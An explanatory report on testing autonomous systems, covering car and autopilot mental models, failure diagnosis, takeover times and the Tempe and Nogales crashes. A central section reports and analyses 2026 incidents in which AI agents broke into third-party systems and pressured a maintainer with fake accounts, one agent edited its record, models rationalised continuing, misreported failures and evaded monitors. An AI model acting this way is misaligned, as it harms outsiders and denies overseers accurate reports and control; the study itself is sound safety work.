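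Drivers then come up with their own explanations for what their cars do. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 owners of partly automated cars in the United States, most of them Tesla drivers. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and concluded that the size of the obstacle mattered. Another believed his car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. A third thought the system stopped working on empty roads in North Dakota and Montana because there was too little around for it to detect.

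These theories affect safety because drivers use them to decide when to rely on the car. One driver avoided using the system on crowded seaside streets, which seems prudent whether or not his reasons were right. The driver with the theory about cones will expect the car to hit a fallen branch and may be ready for it. If the next software update teaches the car to avoid branches but not ladders, he can discover the difference only when the car encounters a ladder. Perry and Ammari found that drivers lacked the information to check their theories. Interviews with sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any particular belief is, but they give testers realistic beliefs to test against the car, much as Rushby tested the beliefs of a plausible pilot.

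This difficulty is greater with AI agents, because an agent can combine its tools in ways that neither its developer nor its user has considered. It can describe its plan in ordinary words, but its account of its actions is not always accurate.

Part of such a system may still be small enough for an exhaustive check. Suppose an agent can be set either to ask before every change to a file or to act alone. A user clicks "approve all" and assumes that this applies only to the current task, but the software keeps the setting until the user closes the program. When the next task begins, the agent acts alone while the user believes it will ask. This is the same problem as the autopilot's, and a model checker would find it at once. The check can establish whether the user knows that the agent has permission to act alone, though it cannot predict what the agent will do with that permission.

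For the rest, testers have to measure prediction directly. They can stop a simulation at chosen moments, hide the screen and ask the operator what the machine will do next. Vogl and colleagues used an established test of this type, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Tool, with their aviators. The choice of moments matters more than the average score. An operator who predicts correctly at 45 of 50 stops may have been right at all 40 routine stops but at only five of the ten unusual ones.

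Testers can also plant errors, as in the Australian experiments, and count how many the operator catches. The test needs enough errors to give a precise result. Students in the 2024 experiment received only five pieces of wrong but highly confident advice in each block of 100 missions, so one lapse changed a student's score by 20 percentage points. Adding more errors improves precision, but it also makes the machine seem less reliable than it is, and operators who expect errors look harder for them. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in service, where the machine may run for months before it does something wrong.

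Neither test can cover every case, whereas Murφ could because it had few combinations to check. Operators who predict correctly at 60 randomly chosen stops in a row could still be wrong about 5% of the time, since operators with that error rate would have nearly a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. The result also applies only to the version they saw. After an update to a learned system, their predictions may be out of date even though the display looks the same, so testers have to repeat the measurement with the new version.

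## Finding out why a system misbehaved

The captain whose aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet believed that the altitude capture had failed to arm. An airline that took his word for it would have inspected a button that worked, and the next crew could have made the same mistake. A sound diagnosis takes six steps:

1. Preserve the record before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the system.
2. Reconstruct what the machine and the operator each knew at every moment.
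3. Replay the events and check that the failure happens again.
4. Change one thing at a time and see whether the failure goes away.
5. Attribute the failure to a cause, or to several.
6. Fix the cause and test the fix, including in situations unlike the original one.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. Engineers cannot replay an input that nobody saved, and a software update after a failure may overwrite the version that failed.

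### What to record

Ordinary test instruments measure what a machine did, such as its speed and braking. For an autonomous machine, testers also need to know how its software interpreted the surroundings and which actions it rejected. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which means recording points inside the decision-making software. A natural way to arrange them is to put one at each stage from observation to action.

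Suppose the car that stops for red awnings halts in traffic, and a remote operator is responsible for it. A good record of the first nine seconds might look like this:

| Time | Input | Internal estimate | Options and scores | Display | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Camera image with a red awning | Stop sign, 83% | Stop 0.9, continue 0.2 | "Driving" | Watching another car |
| 2.9 s | Same awning, car stationary | Stop sign, 94% | Wait 0.9, continue 0.1 | "Stop sign" | Opens this car's video |
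| 9.0 s | Same awning, road clear | Stop sign, 94% | Wait 0.8, continue 0.3 | "Stop sign" | Still waiting |

Engineers need the internal estimates to distinguish a misread awning from a brake fault. Without the display column, they might blame the operator for waiting, although the message gave her a good reason to wait. Investigators of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, learned from similar internal estimates that the car's software had kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

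All the columns need to share one clock. In the autopilot case, the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot entered altitude capture mode. If the log of his actions had run 0.2 seconds early, he would appear to have turned the wheel first, and investigators would have looked for a fault that made the autopilot abandon the capture by itself.

A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not compare alternatives, so it has no list of options to save. Engineers instead keep its inputs and the exact software version so that they can run it again later. For an AI agent, the record is a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, each use of a tool and each result. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, which is called compaction. Investigators need both the original text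 and the summary, because the agent works from the summary after compaction.

The machine should not be able to alter the record. Scientific American reports that one AI agent, when challenged about its conduct in a 2026 test, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Investigators also have to know which records to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

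### Replaying the failure and changing one thing

If the software has no randomness and the record is complete, a replay should reproduce the failure exactly. If it does not, the record is missing something that mattered. Many autonomous systems behave randomly, however, so a single replay of them proves little. Engineers have to run many replays and compare failure rates.

Suppose an AI agent directs delivery robots in a warehouse and sometimes sends one into a closed aisle. Engineers suspect that the message it received, "Aisle 4 unavailable", is too vague. They replay the situation 200 times with this message and 200 times with "Aisle 4 closed, do not enter", changing nothing else. The agent sends a robot into the aisle 12 times with the first message (6%) and four times with the second (2%).

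With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two failure rates and *n* as the number of runs for each message, the usual 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The square root is 1.95 percentage points, so the interval is 4 ± 3.8 points, or roughly 0.2 to 7.8. The new wording may prevent most of the failures or hardly any. The formula is also only approximate when failures are this rare. By an exact calculation, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such comparisons even if the wording made no difference. With 800 runs for each message and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to between 2.1 and 5.9 points.

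A team that tries ten useless changes has about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work at the 95% level, so it should confirm a promising change with fresh runs. All 400 replays also start from the same moment, so they provide much more evidence about that moment than about the next closed aisle, where the agent may have a different history.

Even a clear result does not identify a single cause. In the awning example, recolouring the awning prevents the stop, but a display that showed the camera image beside the words "Stop sign" might have let the operator end the stop within seconds. Engineers could fairly attribute the delay to both the vision software and the display. They also need to test a fix on cases they did not use to design it, since it can still fail on the road. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a software update.

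### AI agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, two organisations applied this kind of diagnosis to AI agents that had attacked real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic investigated four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The models went beyond the practice network and broke into third-party systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

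Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. It treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

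For the new diagnosis, the researchers cut each transcript at a chosen moment, edited what the model had in front of it and let the model continue many times. In the longer replays, another model simulated the responses of the outside systems. They examined three of the incidents in depth:

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside its test about as often |
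| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted on the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the target that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
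| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It never acted |
| Unreleased research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of unedited replays |
| Unreleased research model | Offered a way to abandon the task without penalty | It always did so within four turns of losing its assigned target |

The replays suggest that the three incidents had different causes, although they look alike from the outside. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so it was stopped by evidence that it lacked permission, not by evidence that the company was real. The research model's assigned target had disappeared because the test environment shut the target down automatically after 24 hours, and the model had no way to stop. Mythos 5 disregarded ample evidence that it was on the real internet.

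In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, an agent could not get a message to its supervisors. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of an error in the test software. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine.

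The researchers also used replays to test the timing of instructions. They reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. The runs in the incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, so a limit stated only at the start may well have little effect by the end.

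Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training, but it did find a likely contributor. While developing Mythos 5, it had dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises later averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake.

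The replays begin partway through a transcript that already contains the model's earlier conduct, so some of the misbehaviour may be a continuation of what came before. The method cannot easily avoid this problem. Other language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

#### The UK's replay of its own incident

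On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, so an accidental connection cannot explain the incident. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

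UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's inquiry, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They first reconstructed the model's context. The summary produced by compaction used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, so the model's own notes misdescribed its situation. The researchers replaced these words with neutral terms in all their replays, so the results do not show how much the original wording contributed to the attack.

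They then added up to 16 statements to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no statements to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

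Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find the three cases worrying. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. But the explicit prohibition also cut the rate from 100% to 12%, which 16 facts had failed to do. This agrees with the replays of Opus 4.7, in which an operator's prohibition worked but a business record did not. A tester who wants to keep an agent away from something should forbid it explicitly rather than expect the agent to infer the limit from the facts.

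The two inquiries got different results when they tested whether telling Mythos 5 the facts plainly would stop it. In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous line was enough to make the model drop its original plan, whereas the institute's 16 statements changed nothing. The comparison is only rough because the incidents were different. Placement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model received and the institute put its statements in a summary of past work.

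To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly cited harm or the limits of the task in its reasoning, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to carry out the attack. A tester who recorded only outcomes would have passed both models, even though a more capable model with GPT-5.5's disposition might have gone ahead.

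### When a model suspects a test

The sixth step of a diagnosis is to test the fix. Anthropic's newer models misbehave less in both organisations' tests, but they also recognise tests more often, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Two kinds of suspicion distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in the real world, because it expects no one to get hurt, whereas one that thinks testers are checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

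A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects that its conduct is being tested. If it suspects a test in one run out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 18.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in nine runs out of ten, they will measure 3.8%, a drop of about four-fifths, even though the successor is no safer in service.

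Comparing only the runs without stated suspicion does not solve this, because a model does not always write down what it suspects. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible conduct test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers by inviting the model to think about a purpose it had not considered. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates of newer Claude models to better conduct.

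The opposite problem affects GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% figure may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, so the institute left the model out of its main analysis of the incident.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it built its own simulated security exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation.

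The last two figures are far above the 1% and 0.3% that the institute measured for the same models. Anthropic counted more kinds of action as harmful and used software designed to provoke misconduct. Such rates depend heavily on the design of the test, so they are better for ranking models within one test than for predicting how they will behave in use.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when the model has said that nothing is real. This is sound advice, because the models that attacked real systems had often said the same. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal work. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one, or that it would behave differently in a real setting.

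### How far a machine's account of itself counts as evidence

Investigators can ask an AI agent why it did something, which they can't do with an autopilot. The answer is useful only if it matches what the agent did. METR's tests of o3 gave a reason to doubt such answers, since the model cheated but said it disapproved of cheating when asked.

The institute's replays show the same gap in more detail. At each stage, the researchers let one copy of a model continue its task and asked another copy whether continuing would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued when the copy they asked answered yes. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

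Anthropic's research model failed a similar check within single answers. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

#### Reasoning written during the task

The inquiries found that the reasoning a model writes as it works was slanted too, though it might be more reliable than an answer to a later question. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% of them that way, so it could interpret the evidence but did not do so during its task.

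Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was staged, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. Models that were merely incompetent should make errors in both directions, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning. They could not confirm this without information about how Anthropic trained the model.

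Slanted reasoning can also mislead software that monitors for misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. But monitors sometimes need the reasoning. In the research model's case, the same monitor would have caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

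#### Answers to an investigator

When researchers question a model after the event, the question itself can influence the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the exchange as a private note. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

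A model's confessions should be treated as cautiously as its denials. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given it this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The research model likewise always admitted at least some bias when a question accused it of explaining away contrary evidence. The transcripts support these admissions, but leading questions can produce agreement whether or not the accusation is true.

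Anthropic also tried to avoid relying on the model's own words by using a tool that translates its internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool translated its internal activity as a sign that the surroundings were real. The translations sometimes contain made-up details, and the company treats the result as a weak hint.

#### Reports that a task is finished

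When an agent says it has completed a task, or that the task is impossible, it is also describing its own conduct. Anthropic used software to search Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. The software flagged 2% of episodes late in training. In about 19% of the flagged episodes, the model invented an excuse to give up, and in about 11% it explained away a failure, for instance by dismissing a failed test as unrelated. The closing report from such a run could easily mislead a user who read nothing else. The remedy is to inspect the work itself, by running the tests on a clean copy or checking that the promised file exists and has the right contents.

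#### Testing an explanation

The replays suggest how investigators can use a machine's account of its behaviour without trusting it. An explanation implies that certain changes would have altered the behaviour, and investigators can make those changes. Opus 4.7's account was that the company was part of the exercise and that it had permission. If this explained its behaviour, a notice withdrawing permission should have stopped most of the activity, and further proof that the company was real should have made little difference. Both happened in the replays. Mythos 5's account was that nothing around it was real. If this explained its behaviour, stronger signs of reality should have held it back, but it acknowledged them and carried on at about the same rate.

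## Testing the handover of control to a human

Many autonomous systems rely on a person to take control during a failure, and that person may have been watching a film a few seconds earlier. Level 3 cars depend on such handovers, as do many drones and test vehicles.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle.

| Step | What happens | What to measure |
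|---|---|---|
| Limit detected | The software registers that it will soon be unable to drive | Time and distance left, and how often the software misses such a limit |
| Takeover request | The car signals with a light, a sound or a vibration | Delay between detection and signal |
| Attention regained | The driver looks up from the film | Time to the first look at the road |
| Situation understood | The driver sees the closed lane and the lorry alongside | Whether the driver can describe both when the tester freezes the simulation |
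| First input | The driver deliberately steers or brakes | Takeover time |
| Stable control | The car holds its lane and a safe gap | Lane position, steering variation, hardest braking, closest approach to a collision |

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. The time budget runs from the request until the system stops controlling the vehicle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how takeover time relates to the time budget.

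Some researchers measure handover time only until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject this measure because it varies little between situations, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is partly a reflex. A tester who used it could record about the same time for every handover and miss the difficult ones.

Even on the later measure, a driver who brakes before understanding the situation scores well. Other measures have similar faults. One group cited by Liang and colleagues judged takeovers by the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, treating a longer time as better. Another group objected that drivers often achieve a long time by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for them. Abrupt braking can also endanger the car behind. Testers therefore need several measures of what happens after the first input.

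### How long people take

There is no standard takeover time. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which the study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers in real cars were faster. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang's team calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

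The real-car figure is less reassuring than it looks because the manufacturers were testing their cars, so the drivers were probably trained and paid to watch the road. Most of the other studies used simulators, where drivers often had something else to do. The difference between the two averages may therefore be due more to the drivers than to whether they were in a simulator or on a road.

Drivers take over more slowly in heavy traffic. In one study in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added at most 0.38 seconds. Age had no significant effect in that study, but in another, where the drivers had been reading, older people took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Adding a vibration to a visual request also shortened the response time of people watching a video, from 2.42 seconds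 to 1.88.

Averages hide the people who matter most to safety. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, has this shape. If *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation, its two parameters are:

*σ*² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and *μ* = ln *m* − *σ*²/2

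The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is then:

1 − Φ[(ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the mean is 2.72 seconds and the standard deviation 1.5 seconds, which lies within the range of 0.80 to 1.84 seconds that the review lists for individual test conditions. Then *σ* is 0.515, *μ* is 0.868 and half of all drivers respond within 2.4 seconds.

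Drivers still need time to avoid the obstacle after they respond, so responding just before the time runs out is not enough. One study in the review gave drivers 3 to 6 seconds after their first input and found that they needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the chosen limit. The table includes this reserve.

| Time budget | Distance covered at 100 km/h | Drivers per 1,000 who respond too late | Drivers per 1,000 with less than 4 seconds left |
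|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 139 m | 75 | 954 |
| 7 s | 194 m | 18 | 327 |
| 8 s | 222 m | 9 | 157 |
| 10 s | 278 m | 3 | 36 |

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would predict that only about 0.2 drivers per 1,000 exceed 8 seconds, which is too low by a factor of about 40. Increasing the standard deviation to 2.5 seconds would also raise the number of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds from three per 1,000 to 20. A real population mixes ages, tasks and traffic conditions, so its spread is likely to be wider than that of any single experiment.

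### How much time to give

People often take longer to take over control when they have a larger time budget. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the mean takeover time rose from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds as the budget rose from 5 to 10 seconds. People may spend some of the extra time looking around, which is desirable. Testers who measure takeover times and then set a budget to cover them therefore cannot assume that those times will hold under the new budget.

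Researchers have most often tested a 7-second time budget for distracted drivers. Two studies in the review found it inadequate or possibly inadequate, and a third found it suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. The 11 studies in the review's main comparison recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang's team subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget and obtained a mean reserve of 6 seconds. Without one study with a 15-second budget, the mean falls to about 5.3 seconds.

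These recommendations probably understate how much time would help. In eight of the 11 studies, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. Finding that 7 seconds is better than 4, for example, doesn't show that 7 is enough.

Liang's team propose that takeover outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve with more time, peak and then decline moderately, because drivers find an unnecessarily early request inefficient or dismiss it as a false alarm. The improvement has good experimental support, but the decline is mostly a hypothesis, which the team say still needs controlled experiments. The studies they cite found that very long budgets did not significantly improve safety, but did not show that they reduce it. In one of these studies, older people preferred 45 seconds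 to 15.

The review's solution is an adaptive time budget, which adds a reserve to a prediction of how long this driver will take in this situation. Sensors in the pedals and steering wheel already provide well-tested data for this, while evidence for measures of visual attention and mental state is still emerging. A good prediction could spare alert drivers a long wait, but a wrong one would give a slow driver less time than a fixed budget would. Testers would therefore have to check the predictor's worst errors as well as its average accuracy.

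### What UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on suitable roads. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows 130 km/h and lane changes. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must sound an increasingly urgent warning and wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, unless a severe failure requires it to stop sooner. The regulation's text, as MarkLines reproduces it, also requires the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens as soon as it makes this request.

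In the worked example, three drivers in 1,000 would fail to take over within the ten seconds. The car would then keep control and brake to a halt, so this would not mean three crashes. Distance is the greater difficulty, because at 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the gentle braking the regulation aims for. The total of 524 metres is further than a car's sensors usually reach. Ten seconds' notice is therefore realistic for a limit that appears on the map, such as the end of a motorway, but not for a mattress in the road, which the car has to handle without the driver's help.

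In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations of their kind. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries put into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

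The new rules distinguish between driving functions that need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, and functions that do not. Where there is a fallback user, the system must check that the person is ready before transferring control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the car security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop.

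Manufacturers have to demonstrate that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's legal commentary *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they do so through a reasoned argument supported by evidence, not through fixed test procedures. The record of the UN sessions in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describes less reliance on strict pass and fail criteria. This is sensible because the systems differ so much, but it leaves more of the decision about what counts as a good handover to manufacturers and testers.

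Some governments already want the handover rules tightened. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of proposals in autumn 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Under these proposals:

- The warning would use light plus sound or vibration, and would grow stronger if the person did not re-engage in time.
- The person would have to be physically able to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately. Touching the wheel would no longer be the test.
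- The system would give up control gradually as the person took it, and could take more control again if the car began to move unsafely.
- If there were too little time for a safe transfer, the car would stop itself and not hand over to someone unprepared.
- The car would suspend activities such as watching films when the transfer began, much as Regulation 157 already requires.

The existing text does not clearly define when a transfer started by the system begins, which would make any measurement of time unreliable. Suppose a car displays "Prepare to drive", waits six seconds and then displays "Take over now", with four seconds remaining. One tester could record a budget of ten seconds and another a budget of four. To fix this, the five sponsors also propose stating that advance notice does not start the transfer.

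Britain separately reported that some requirements in the new rules have no specific provision for assessing them. The working group that will consider such changes will begin its first session on 7 December 2026.

Judging whether the driver has looked in the right places is also harder than it may seem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that lists the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments as relevant zones. The driver might need to look at one zone or several, depending on the situation. For example, a driver who is asked to change lanes and has looked only at the windscreen is not ready, even though they are awake.

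### Why people stop watching

Operators of reliable machines lose attention as well as practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including watching for failures. But experiments had already shown that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for much longer than half an hour if almost nothing happens.

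As automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how operators understand changing situations, called this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). *UN Regulation No 171*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2024, also treats overreliance on systems that assist an attentive driver as a safety risk that grows as the assistance improves.

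People who supervise automation can become much less attentive. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while watching for failures in the software that monitored its engines. They detected 82% of the failures when the software's reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant. A 2014 review by Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers of highly automated cars completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car display as people driving manually.

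However, the same work shows that inattention is not inevitable. When Parasuraman's participants had nothing to do except monitor the software, they caught most failures whatever its reliability. Whether constant reliability was high or low also made little difference, which does not fit a simple rule that people watch less as a machine improves. De Winter's team found that automation could improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if the drivers were motivated or instructed to look, but reduced it when they turned to other tasks.

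The type of task a person is doing at the handover also matters. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over for a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory exercise. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for the pedestrian than for the crash, and the conversation and memory exercise had smaller effects. Neither task required people to look away from the road, so the experiment is weak evidence that reading or watching films would matter as little.

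The evidence points to competition for attention more than to boredom alone. An operator who has a screen while supervising a machine that seldom fails will look at the screen. A Level 3 car permits this, so its designers should expect it.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

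| Before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Calculates a collision course, then holds back any response for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | Looking at the road |
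| 0.02 s | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The designers had added the one-second delay because the software often raised false alarms. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the path it had recorded for Herzberg, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane. The operator had no sign of this until the alert.

A rough calculation shows how much an earlier alert could have helped. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (70 km/h), and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 28 metres. At its travelling speed, the car covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so the operator would have had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. With the takeover times from the worked example, about 86% of drivers would have stopped in time after an alert 5.6 seconds before impact, but only about 9% after an alert at 2.6 seconds.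 An alert at 0.2 seconds would have been too late for any driver to stop.

The repeated reclassification was a sign that the software could not interpret something ahead. A display or quiet tone that reported this uncertainty might have brought the operator's eyes back to the road. Testers could have checked whether it did, and how often it would have been a nuisance. An alert at first detection would be impractical because it would sound for nearly every object at the roadside.

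The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had also recently reduced the crew from two people to one. It is fair to blame the operator for watching her phone, but Uber had good reason, from research since the 1980s, to expect that some operators would stop watching the road.

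### Nogales, 2006

A handover between two people can also go wrong, even when the new controls respond at once. On 25 April 2006, a pilot was flying a Predator B drone on patrol along the US border near Nogales, Arizona. His ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for him and one for a camera operator. When his console froze, he moved control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console.

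Both consoles had the same lever, but it controlled the engine's fuel supply on the console flying the aircraft and the camera's iris on the camera console. The camera console's lever was in the position that cuts off the fuel. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but he did not follow it. When control of the aircraft passed to the camera console, its lever began controlling the fuel supply and the engine stopped.

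The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why. He cut the radio link because the drone was programmed to climb if it lost contact, then fly a set course until someone could reconnect. But its engine had stopped, so it could not climb, and it crashed without hurting anyone.

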